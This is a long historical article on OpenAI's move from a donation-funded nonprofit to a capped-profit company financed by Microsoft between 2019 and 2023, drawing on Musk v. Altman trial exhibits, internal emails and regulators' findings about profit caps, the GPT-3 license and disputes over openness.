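# OpenAI's commercial turn through the Microsoft partnership, 2019–2023

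## From research charity to Microsoft's first billion, 2015–2019

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations. By the end of 2023 it was selling access to its AI models through a for-profit company that capped its investors' returns, and it did its computing on the machines of Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to it. OpenAI laid the groundwork for this change in the years up to July 2019, when Microsoft agreed to invest its first $1 billion.

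When it announced the Microsoft deal, OpenAI (2019) described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. OpenAI mostly rented it from cloud providers, companies that hire out the computers in their data centers.

Much of the inside evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, brought in 2024 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, with Microsoft also a defendant. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether he was right, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents, noted that Musk's side picked many of the exhibits to support his claims. OpenAI has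 answered with its own selections. The most reliable guide is Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's order letting the case against OpenAI go to trial, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Neither side contested its account of the facts, except where she noted a dispute.

### The founding promise

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit that would advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The co-chairs were Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Altman, then head of the startup incubator Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever directed the research and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. According to the order on FindLaw, the four had concluded that "someone other than Google"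 should develop AGI, and that their organization should not exist for anyone's private gain.

The wording of the promise has changed slightly since launch. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted that day in *OpenAI Announced*, AI should spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's own page now has only "as possible".

OpenAI also announced at launch that its funders had committed $1 billion, but the nonprofit received far less. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI (2024) put the total at under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else. Brockman and Altman had first planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to use the $1 billion figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not. The court puts Musk's gifts at about $38 million, of which $12.7 million went to office rent.

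### The funding debate of 2017

Compute became the pressing problem in 2017, while OpenAI was training a system to play the team video game Dota 2. Sutskever argued for more of it in emails that OpenAI (2024) published in December 2024. In June he told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. University labs had been able to keep up with Google, he said, because nobody could spread one experiment across hundreds of chips. Researchers had recently learned to do so, which made the smallest cluster worth having 10 to 100 times larger. In July he asked to go from 600 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000. The equipment would cost at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run over the next year, and the hardware budget would then have to grow exponentially every year. He thought AGI was possible "with less than $10B in hardware".

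The case for billions rested on these forecasts, and the same memo included a prediction that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. OpenAI's immediate needs were much smaller. In notes from that November, Brockman estimated that it would need at most $150 million in 2018 and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Still, $150 million for one year was about as much as all of OpenAI's donors ever gave it, and it is hard to see how donations could have kept up even if its needs had grown more slowly than Sutskever projected.

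By July the founders were considering other structures. Brockman proposed staying a nonprofit until the end of 2017, becoming a for-profit AI and hardware company in 2018, and perhaps becoming a government project later. They also discussed merging with Cerebras, a chip startup. Musk had suggested an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit even before the launch, and he was ready to act. On the August night when OpenAI's system beat the best human players at one-on-one Dota, he called the win "the triggering event".

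Musk then asked for the chief executive's job and more than half of the equity. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. In mid-September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, which the founders' emails call a "B-corp". On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email they admitted that the thought of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions. Musk replied that this was the final straw, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

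Another idea was to attach OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". The court's order attributes that proposal to Musk, while OpenAI says the phrase comes from an email he forwarded in February 2018 with the comment that it was "exactly right". Musk backed the idea in both accounts, but OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla.

Musk describes the negotiation differently. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, he testified that he had found his co-founders "somewhat disingenuous" and that they really wanted a for-profit in which they held as many shares as possible. According to Quartz (2026), he said he would have accepted a small for-profit subsidiary "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog". Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* reported that he also admitted having the B-corp papers filed, but said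 the company turned out not to be needed. That admission makes it hard to present him as a defender of a purely charitable OpenAI in 2017, though it does not settle whether his co-founders were honest with him.

### Brockman's notes

The most awkward evidence on that question is a set of private notes by Brockman, which Musk's lawyers obtained in the lawsuit and call a diary. In September 2017 Brockman wrote of "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On November 6, after talking with Sutskever, he recorded the conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making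 the billions". Altman and Brockman had meanwhile assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, and in January 2018 Brockman was still promising to try his best to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

OpenAI replied with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). It explained that Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for some time, and signing a promise not to poach staff. By OpenAI's account, Brockman thought it would be deceptive to accept those terms and then set up a for-profit anyway, so the two men never accepted them and nobody lied.

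The fuller text supports some of this. Right after the line about a lie, Brockman tries to word a statement saying that they have concerns and want to see what fundraising brings, and his ranked options put a well-funded nonprofit second, behind a B-corp. But OpenAI also maintains that the preference for a for-profit "was not a secret", which is hard to reconcile with Brockman's expectation that Musk would "correctly" say they had not been honest with him about it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion. That doesn't prove what motivated him in 2017, but it explains why Musk's lawyer pressed him on the $1 billion line.

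### Musk leaves

Over the winter the founders tried to raise money. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed in mid-January 2018 to an initial coin offering, a sale of newly issued digital tokens, that would raise $10 billion. On January 31 he turned against the idea and wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that evening that the people they had approached showed "appetite for donations" and "very large appetite for investments".

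Musk resigned from the board on February 20, 2018. OpenAI cited a conflict of interest at the time, since Tesla was doing more AI work (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). OpenAI now says that Musk quit because he thought it could not succeed without billions of dollars and planned to build AGI at Tesla, and that he wished the others well in raising the money. He kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020, contributing nearly $10 million more.

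Musk also had some warning of what came next. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and got no reply to either. The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk, asked at trial about OpenAI becoming a for-profit, said he had read "just the headline" and skipped the fine print. In December 2018, he told the founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He therefore agreed with them about how much money OpenAI needed, but they had parted over who would control what it built.

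### The capped-profit company

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit limited partnership with a structure it had designed for itself. The nonprofit was the general partner, so its board controlled the company. Investors and employees were limited partners, who held stakes but did not run the business. Each signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake.

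As a second safeguard, only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision to pay out money. The strength of this safeguard depends largely on what counts as a stake. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the board while his charitable foundation was among the first investors.

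OpenAI also set a profit cap, the most an investor could ever receive. It negotiated the cap in advance with each partner, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion.

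OpenAI presented this as a first step toward making sure that "most of the value" it created would benefit everyone. If it succeeded, it expected to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its partners. OpenAI announced the multiple but not the total. Its corporate witness testified in the lawsuit that the cap was "north of $250 billion" and that the company had to meet it before the nonprofit shared in what remained. If the cap were exactly $250 billion, a company that paid out $300 billion over its life would send $50 billion to the charity, and the charity would get the larger share only once payouts passed $500 billion. The promise could therefore hold only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable enterprises in history, and with any lesser success the structure would work much like an ordinary company's.

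Before Microsoft signed, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote in an internal email of July 14, 2019, that OpenAI's profit cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", and she doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". GeekWire found the email among the exhibits. Her remark is more telling because she had no stake in making OpenAI look bad.

According to the order, the nonprofit also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. OpenAI told the public that the company now employed most of its staff, around 100 people, but did not mention the intellectual property. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the details of the cap.

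Outsiders were quickly divided over OpenAI's new structure. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) joked about "partial inurement", a play on the rule that insiders may not profit from a charity's income, and reported that OpenAI would cease to be a nonprofit. This overstated the change, since the charity survived and kept control. TechCrunch suggested that limiting investors' returns to 10 or 20 times their investment, rather than 100, might have achieved much the same. *OpenAI Under Fire*, which summarizes an investigation by the reporter Karen Hao, says critics called the 100-fold limit a ploy to promote exaggerated expectations.

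The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan gave an even-handed assessment in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, which he wrote the day after the announcement and published later. He argued that if you believe AGI could come soon from large amounts of compute plus a few insights, then you need money for hardware and talent, investors need a reason to provide it, and the cap and the nonprofit board are sensible attempts to protect the mission. The critics understood this argument but did not think OpenAI believed it. Irpan cautiously accepted the new structure, but he also set out the critics' worry that, having restructured once, OpenAI could do so again or raise the cap from 100 times to 1,000.

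### Why Microsoft paid

Microsoft was interested in OpenAI from the start, partly because Amazon was already backing it. The launch announcement listed Amazon's cloud business among the donors, and the next day Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his staff whether anyone had called them. In 2016 OpenAI switched to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in a deal that gave it $60 million of computing for $10 million.

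In August 2017 Altman asked for far more, about $300 million at list prices, to continue the Dota work. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, estimated that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million in extra revenue to make sense, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google. The executives expressed many doubts in their emails, which run to January 2018. "I can't tell what research they are doing," Nadella wrote in the thread quoted by Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026). Harry Shum, the head of AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. But the executives did not want to lose OpenAI. Zander's worst case was that it would leave for Amazon, bad-mouth Azure and then produce a big innovation for a competitor.

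Altman came back in March 2018, weeks after Musk's resignation, with a plan for a commercial venture selling AI training hardware and related services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

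Musk's lawyers made this email a centerpiece of their case against Microsoft. Testifying in May 2026, Scott said that he had only been asking whether OpenAI was in a position to pursue such plans, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board. Later in 2018, he learned over dinner that Hoffman was investing in the new company, GeekWire reported from the hearing. That would have answered his worry about Hoffman, but it does less to explain the rest of the email, in which he referred to donors in the plural and objected to a closed company growing out of an open one. Scott also testified that he had not known at the time whether OpenAI released its technology openly. Musk's lawyer then produced an earlier email in which Scott was told that OpenAI shared its work.

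Google changed Scott's mind about the investment, for reasons given in an email exchange between Nadella and Scott (2019), *Thoughts on OpenAI*, dated June 12, 2019. The exchange first became public in the US antitrust case against Google, so Musk's lawyers did not select it. Scott had dismissed the AI labs' game-playing contests as stunts. Then he saw the labs use the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy, and he became "very, very worried". Even with Google's design, Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of BERT-large, a Google language model, because its computing systems were inadequate. Google had already had the model for at least six months by then. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood as the explanation of "why I want us to do this".

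Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board for the $1 billion that same month. OpenAI would bring expertise that Microsoft lacked, and its demands as a customer would show Azure's engineers what they had to build. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, disagreed and wanted the company to "just do our own", as Nadella recalled in his deposition. Nadella and Scott prevailed because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Hood expected Microsoft to make more from selling cloud services to OpenAI than from any capped return.

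Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft had taken an enormous risk on a lab that nobody else was willing to fund, GeekWire reported. The risk was real, and perhaps no one else would have invested as much. But OpenAI already had other investors, and in 2018 Microsoft executives had worried about losing it to Amazon.

### The first billion

The companies announced the deal on July 22, 2019. Microsoft paid $1 billion for a stake in OpenAI LP with rights to up to $20 billion of its profits. By capping Microsoft's return at 20 times its investment, OpenAI kept its promise of lower multiples for later investors. Outsiders could not check this, because OpenAI declined to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was.

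Under a second contract, the joint development agreement, Microsoft would be the only cloud supplier to both the nonprofit and the company, and would build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models. The first machine was ready within six months. Microsoft also won exclusive commercial rights to one model for a year. Kahn noted that some of the billion would probably flow back to Microsoft, since OpenAI now had to buy its cloud computing from Azure.

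Microsoft (2019) called itself OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercializing new technology. OpenAI acknowledged that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it planned to license some of its pre-AGI technology instead. This was a step away from its public position four months earlier, in March, when it said it was concentrating on new technologies, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI.

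Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, told Kahn that anyone who had believed Musk and Altman were building something for the good of mankind was fooling themselves. Brockman saw no contradiction, because licensing would pay for the work on AGI. He said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology and would refuse a license that went against its mission.

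## The GPT-3 API, Microsoft's exclusive license and the turn away from openness, 2020–2023

In February 2019, five months before the Microsoft deal, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full model. A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone who has them can run the model, modify it and pass it on, and once the weights are published, they can't be recalled. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write phishing emails and fake news, so it chose a "staged release", publishing smaller versions first and watching for abuse before releasing larger ones. It published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse, as OpenAI (2024) explained to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency.

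VentureBeat reported that some critics thought OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 shut out scientists who could not afford to reproduce the model, while others called it a publicity stunt. But OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 to the public, and it now had a procedure it could repeat. It chose a different approach for GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

### The first product

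On June 11, 2020, OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an application programming interface (API) that let other companies' software use GPT-3 over the internet. A developer sent text to the model, which returned the text it predicted would come next. For example, a developer who wanted to turn plain English into computer commands could send a few sentences paired with commands, add a new sentence, and get back a command for it. Developers could also train the model further on their own examples. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, quoted Brockman as saying that customers needed "no machine learning expertise".

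OpenAI kept the model and let customers use it through the API. At first it offered the API only as a private test, free for two months, to applicants it approved. Early users included Reddit, the legal technology company Casetext and Latitude, which makes the game AI Dungeon. OpenAI reviewed each application before launch, asking how risky it was, who would use it and how freely they could generate text. It cut off anyone who used the model for spam or harassment.

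OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the model. The revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The largest models were so expensive to run that few users besides larger companies could have benefited from the weights. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by restricting access, which it could not do after releasing the weights.

The argument about misuse has held up well. In its 2024 comments to the government, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the hackers could have run the models unobserved on their own hardware if the weights had been public. It's harder to tell how much this worry influenced OpenAI in 2020. TechTalks noticed that OpenAI had warned loudly about GPT-2 but said much less about the dangers of the far more capable GPT-3 once it had that model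 to sell.

Running costs are a weaker reason. GPT-3 needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory, according to VentureBeat, several times what any single AI chip could then hold, so a small business would have struggled to run it. That is a good reason to offer an API, but OpenAI could have released the weights too, and universities and cloud companies would have found a use for them. OpenAI also kept back the smaller versions of GPT-3, which were much cheaper to run.

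Revenue explains the decision more directly. Estimates of GPT-3's training cost ranged from $4.6 million, in TechTalks, to more than $12 million, in VentureBeat. OpenAI could hardly have charged much for a model that any cloud company could download and host.

This was a quick change of plan. In May 2019 Altman had told TechCrunch that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had "no idea how we may one day generate revenue". That July OpenAI said that building a product would mean changing its focus. Eleven months later it wrote that the API had "pushed us to sharpen our focus" on general-purpose AI. That claim has some merit, because the API sold the research model with little added to it, and many of OpenAI's own teams used it to save engineering work. It probably distracted the researchers less than a conventional app would have. But it was still a product, and OpenAI had to approve and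 support its customers. Altman told Vanian that he did not think OpenAI could succeed in its mission without doing such things along the way.

### What "exclusive" meant

On September 22, 2020, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft had licensed GPT-3, but they described the deal differently. In Microsoft's post, Kevin Scott wrote that the company would "exclusively license" the model, in a way that "democratizes AI technology". OpenAI (2020) wrote, without using the word "exclusive", that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services" and that API customers would see no change.

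Both descriptions were accurate but incomplete. Microsoft got the model's code, which OpenAI had never shared publicly, and could offer GPT-3 to its own customers, according to Vice's *OpenAI Exclusively Licensed Its Language-Generating Software to Microsoft*. Everyone else could send text to the API and get text back. OpenAI itself still sold access to the model, so the exclusivity applied to other companies. A rival such as Amazon or Google could use the API like any other customer but could not get a copy of GPT-3 to run on its own machines or build into its own software.

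Developers lost nothing that day, as OpenAI's spokesperson stressed to Vice, but they depended on access that OpenAI could withdraw, while Microsoft had the technology itself. Greg Gottesman, whose Seattle startup studio was building several prototypes on GPT-3, told GeekWire he hoped that "the platform will remain open".

OpenAI presented the license as part of the partnership it had announced in 2019. The development agreement from that July gave Microsoft exclusive commercial rights to one model for a year and, according to the order on FindLaw, barred OpenAI from making that model open source during that time. The model was probably GPT-3, since OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights within months of signing. But the order does not name the model, and neither of the 2020 announcements mentions a one-year term, so the GPT-3 license may have been granted on other terms.

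The answer affects how to read OpenAI's three reasons, because if GPT-3 was the model, then for at least a year the company's contract prevented it from releasing the weights, regardless of its views on misuse or running costs. OpenAI updated its explanation of the API on September 18, four days before it announced the license, but still did not mention any obligation to Microsoft.

The API is also hard to reconcile with the 2019 contract as described by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated the partnership after Altman's brief dismissal in 2023. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft was initially "solely responsible" for commercializing new technology from the partnership. Yet OpenAI launched the API in June 2020, and Vanian reported that Microsoft was not helping to sell or market it. The 2021 contract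 permitted OpenAI to commercialize something, but the CMA redacted what it was.

Microsoft evidently did not object, since Scott's post said OpenAI would continue to offer its API, which ran on Azure. Microsoft may have given permission, or the contract may have been more flexible than the CMA's one-line summary in a footnote suggests. According to the California news site Piedmont Exedra, Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had let OpenAI keep the right to commercialize its own technology, but he was describing all three investment deals together. Neither the CMA nor the court's order explains what entitled OpenAI to sell the API in 2020.

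### "The opposite of open"

Critics objected within days. Oren Etzioni, who ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that OpenAI "should be renamed ClosedAI" and was effectively a for-profit company. GeekWire also quoted MIT Technology Review as saying that OpenAI was meant to benefit humanity and was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world". Musk wrote on Twitter that the license seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

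In August 2020, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime skeptic of large language models, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained in MIT Technology Review that OpenAI kept putting off their requests to study GPT-3, although it had given journalists access. They had to ask a colleague to run their tests. OpenAI had a program for academics, but it said it had tens of thousands of applicants, was starting with very few, and was giving priority to research on fairness and representation. Scientists who wanted to check OpenAI's claims about GPT-3 needed the company's permission, which they had not needed to study GPT-2.

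Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, defended the deal. He told GeekWire that Microsoft was better equipped than OpenAI to license the technology, and that OpenAI had been forced to become more commercial to compete with corporate labs. "I don't begrudge them that," he said. He also thought GPT-3 was not a fundamental advance because it only scaled up existing methods. If so, that could have made the license more important, since the method was already public but an outsider would have needed millions of dollars to reproduce the trained weights.

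Scott argued in defense that Microsoft would spread the technology widely. He wanted its AI platform to reach everyone, including researchers and hobbyists, and said this would take more people than any one large company could supply. His argument was about how many people could use GPT-3, while Etzioni and Musk objected to who controlled it.

Microsoft's leaders took the criticism seriously in private. According to notes from an October 2020 meeting, executives did not want "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning". The judge presumed that the missing word was OpenAI. Nadella said they needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". Musk's side submitted the notes, and Microsoft declined to comment when GeekWire wrote about them and the other exhibits. "Effectively owning" could be the executives' own view or their summary of what outsiders were saying,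 and GeekWire took it as the latter. In December 2015, Nadella had similarly wondered how OpenAI could stay truly "open" if it was tied to Amazon's cloud alone, and by 2020 Microsoft was its only cloud supplier.

Musk objected to the GPT-3 license, but Nadella testified in court that Musk had never contacted him about it, though they had each other's phone numbers, GeekWire reported.

### Whether openness was meant to last

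People in this dispute used "open" in at least three senses: publishing research, releasing weights, and sharing the benefits of AI widely. OpenAI's record differs for each.

| Model | Research | Weights | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Published | Released in stages | Anyone |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Published | Withheld from the public | Approved API customers; Microsoft in its own products |
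| GPT-4 (2023) | Test results, but few technical details | Withheld from the public | Paying ChatGPT users, API customers and users of Microsoft's products |

When Musk sued, OpenAI replied that its mission had never required it to open-source AGI and that he knew this. Its best evidence is an email exchange from early January 2016, about three weeks after OpenAI launched. Sutskever worried that someone unscrupulous with enormous amounts of hardware could build an unsafe AI that would rapidly grow more powerful. He told Musk that as OpenAI came closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". The court document on Internal Tech Emails shows that Musk answered "Yup", with Altman and Brockman copied in.

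OpenAI quoted the email in the main text of its March 2024 post but left out the end of the sentence. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* includes the missing words, in which Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI omitted them again in an April 2025 court filing.

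OpenAI (2025) also cited, in support of its position, a June 2015 exchange in which Musk agreed to keep discussing with Altman what they should and shouldn't open-source. It quoted the nonprofit's founding certificate, under which the organization would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit where applicable". The judge quoted the same passage in the order but left out "where applicable", the words that help OpenAI most.

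All this makes it hard for Musk to maintain that his co-founders promised him permanent open source, but it's much less useful as a defense of what OpenAI did in 2020. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to become less open as powerful AI came near, but Altman didn't describe GPT-3 that way. In July 2020 he tweeted that it made "very silly mistakes" and was "just a very early glimpse" of what was coming. Sutskever also wrote nothing in the email about giving one company a model that the public could not have. Because the email was private, the researchers OpenAI was recruiting had to rely on its public promises about publishing and patents, and the clause about recruitment suggests Sutskever knew how much those promises appealed to them.

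### GPT-4

OpenAI continued to publish a good deal of its research after 2020. Its paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and design and the make-up of its training data. In March 2023 it released GPT-4 with a technical report that covered the model's results on exams and other tests but omitted its size, design, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety in the report as reasons for the omissions.

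Sutskever told The Verge that week that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly, because it made no sense to open-source something that would one day be extremely powerful. He had made a similar argument in a 2016 email, which gave danger as the only reason for secrecy. But he now also said that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft may also have limited its choices. In the CMA's account of the terms, one sentence begins "Neither Party can make OpenAI's models" and the rest is blacked out. The missing words could be a ban on open-sourcing, which would extend the rule from 2019, but other restrictions would also fit.

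OpenAI still published the weights of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech, but it withheld those of the language models at the center of its business. In August 2025, six months after Altman wrote on Reddit that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2.

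## The 2021 and 2023 investments and the influence they gave Microsoft

In February 2021, while negotiating a second investment with Microsoft, Altman emailed its executives that he was happy to move well away from the draft terms and that his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". GeekWire found the email among the exhibits Musk's side filed. Founders often talk to investors this way, but in 2019 OpenAI had required its investors to accept that its mission came before their returns.

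The companies closed the deal that March. According to the court order in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, Microsoft invested $2 billion in exchange for rights to up to $12 billion. The companies also rewrote the 2019 development agreement so that Microsoft would build more supercomputing capacity and gain wider rights to sell the resulting technology. Neither company announced the investment. It became public in January 2023, when Fortune (2023) saw documents showing that Microsoft had already invested $3 billion, three times the publicly known amount.

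By February 2022 Altman wanted to change who controlled the company. He told Microsoft that having a nonprofit in charge of a for-profit business had caused problems "as we become a more commercial effort". His plan aimed in part to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". US tax law bars a charity from serving private interests to any substantial degree, and that risk grew as OpenAI became more commercial. Ending the charity's control would have reduced the risk but also removed the main safeguard OpenAI had offered the public in 2019. OpenAI did not go through with the plan at the time. According to the CMA, a company wholly owned by the nonprofit still managed the business under the 2023 contracts.

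### The revenue goal and the $10 billion

In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had built its personal computer around an operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier that later overtook IBM. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'* treats the email as proof that Microsoft invested to survive.

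Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, GeekWire reported. He said Microsoft had therefore diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams and was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". He wanted to make sure Microsoft had rights to the technology and kept developing its own expertise.

Inside OpenAI, the most-cited goal of 2022 was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, who then ran its applied AI and partnerships. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach this figure to justify the next investment. Murati testified that Altman told her the goal was important for continued funding from Microsoft. OpenAI expanded its sales and marketing staff and built up its business with corporate customers.

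This is the clearest evidence that Microsoft's money changed what OpenAI worked on, but it depends on Altman's account of what Microsoft wanted, and he may have found the demand useful for motivating his staff. Microsoft apparently didn't treat the goal as a strict condition, since it invested even though OpenAI's 2022 revenue was less than $30 million, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up*. Former employees told Kahn that the 2019 investment had already pushed OpenAI toward commercial products and language models at the expense of other research.

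OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the chatbot reached 100 million users within two months. Two of the nonprofit's directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of the launch from Twitter. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months but acknowledged that he probably had not emailed it about this release. In mid-January Nadella texted him to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT, adding that sooner was best. Altman was already in a hurry because OpenAI had run out of computing capacity. About two weeks later he told Nadella that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people.

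The companies announced the new investment on January 23, 2023. They had been negotiating since the previous summer, before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft (2023) called it a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" without giving a figure, but the court order later confirmed the $10 billion that the press had reported. Kahn suspected that Microsoft would provide much of it as computing rather than cash, though neither company said in its announcement whether it would. Microsoft also said that each company could now commercialize the technology independently. OpenAI (2023) stressed that it remained a capped-profit company governed by the nonprofit, and that this structure let it raise capital without sacrificing its commitments to safety and to sharing the benefits of AI.

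The investment contracts were to run until 2030. OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure and buy a series of supercomputers from Microsoft. Microsoft got an exclusive license to OpenAI's intellectual property, while OpenAI kept identical rights for itself. The license was far broader than the GPT-3 license of 2020 but did not cover AGI. Each company could sell the technology, within limits that the CMA redacted, and owed the other a share of the revenue. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* gives Microsoft's reported share as roughly 20%.

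### What Microsoft stood to earn

In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo showing a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion it would have invested. The $92 billion equals the sum of the three profit caps in the court order, so it was the most Microsoft could receive under the original caps, whatever it expected to earn. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) nonetheless presents it as a target, and GeekWire called it a projection. Nadella confirmed the figures when he testified and said the return could just as easily have been zero.

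According to a footnote in the memo, the limit would rise by 20% a year starting in 2025. Four increases, the last in January 2028, would raise a cap to about 2.07 times its original size. The sources differ on which caps would grow. The order on FindLaw applies the increase only to the $60 billion cap from 2023, while GeekWire's trial report and The Next Web apply it to the whole $92 billion. GeekWire says that total could roughly double within four years.

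| Investment | Amount ($ billion) | Original cap ($ billion) | Multiple | After four increases, 2023 cap only ($ billion) | After four increases, all caps ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 41.5 |
| March 2021 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 24.9 |
| January 2023 | 10 | 60 | 6 | 124.4 | 124.4 |
| Total | 13 | 92 | 7.1 | 156.4 | 190.8 |

The judge's version is safer to rely on because she worked from the contracts. But the total doubles in four years only if all three caps rise. The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) also cited a report in The Information that payouts to investors generally could rise by 20% a year. The judge may have been describing the new investment without saying what happened to the older caps.

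On either reading, the increases undercut OpenAI's 2019 plan to give later investors lower multiples. Microsoft's multiple fell from 20 to 6 in 2021 and stayed at 6 in 2023, but the seventh increase, in January 2031, would have raised the multiple on the 2023 money back above 20. The nonprofit would have received the surplus only if OpenAI's payouts exceeded a limit that doubled about every four years. OpenAI did not mention the increases when it announced that it remained a capped-profit company. At most one increase took effect, because a new deal removed Microsoft's caps in October 2025.

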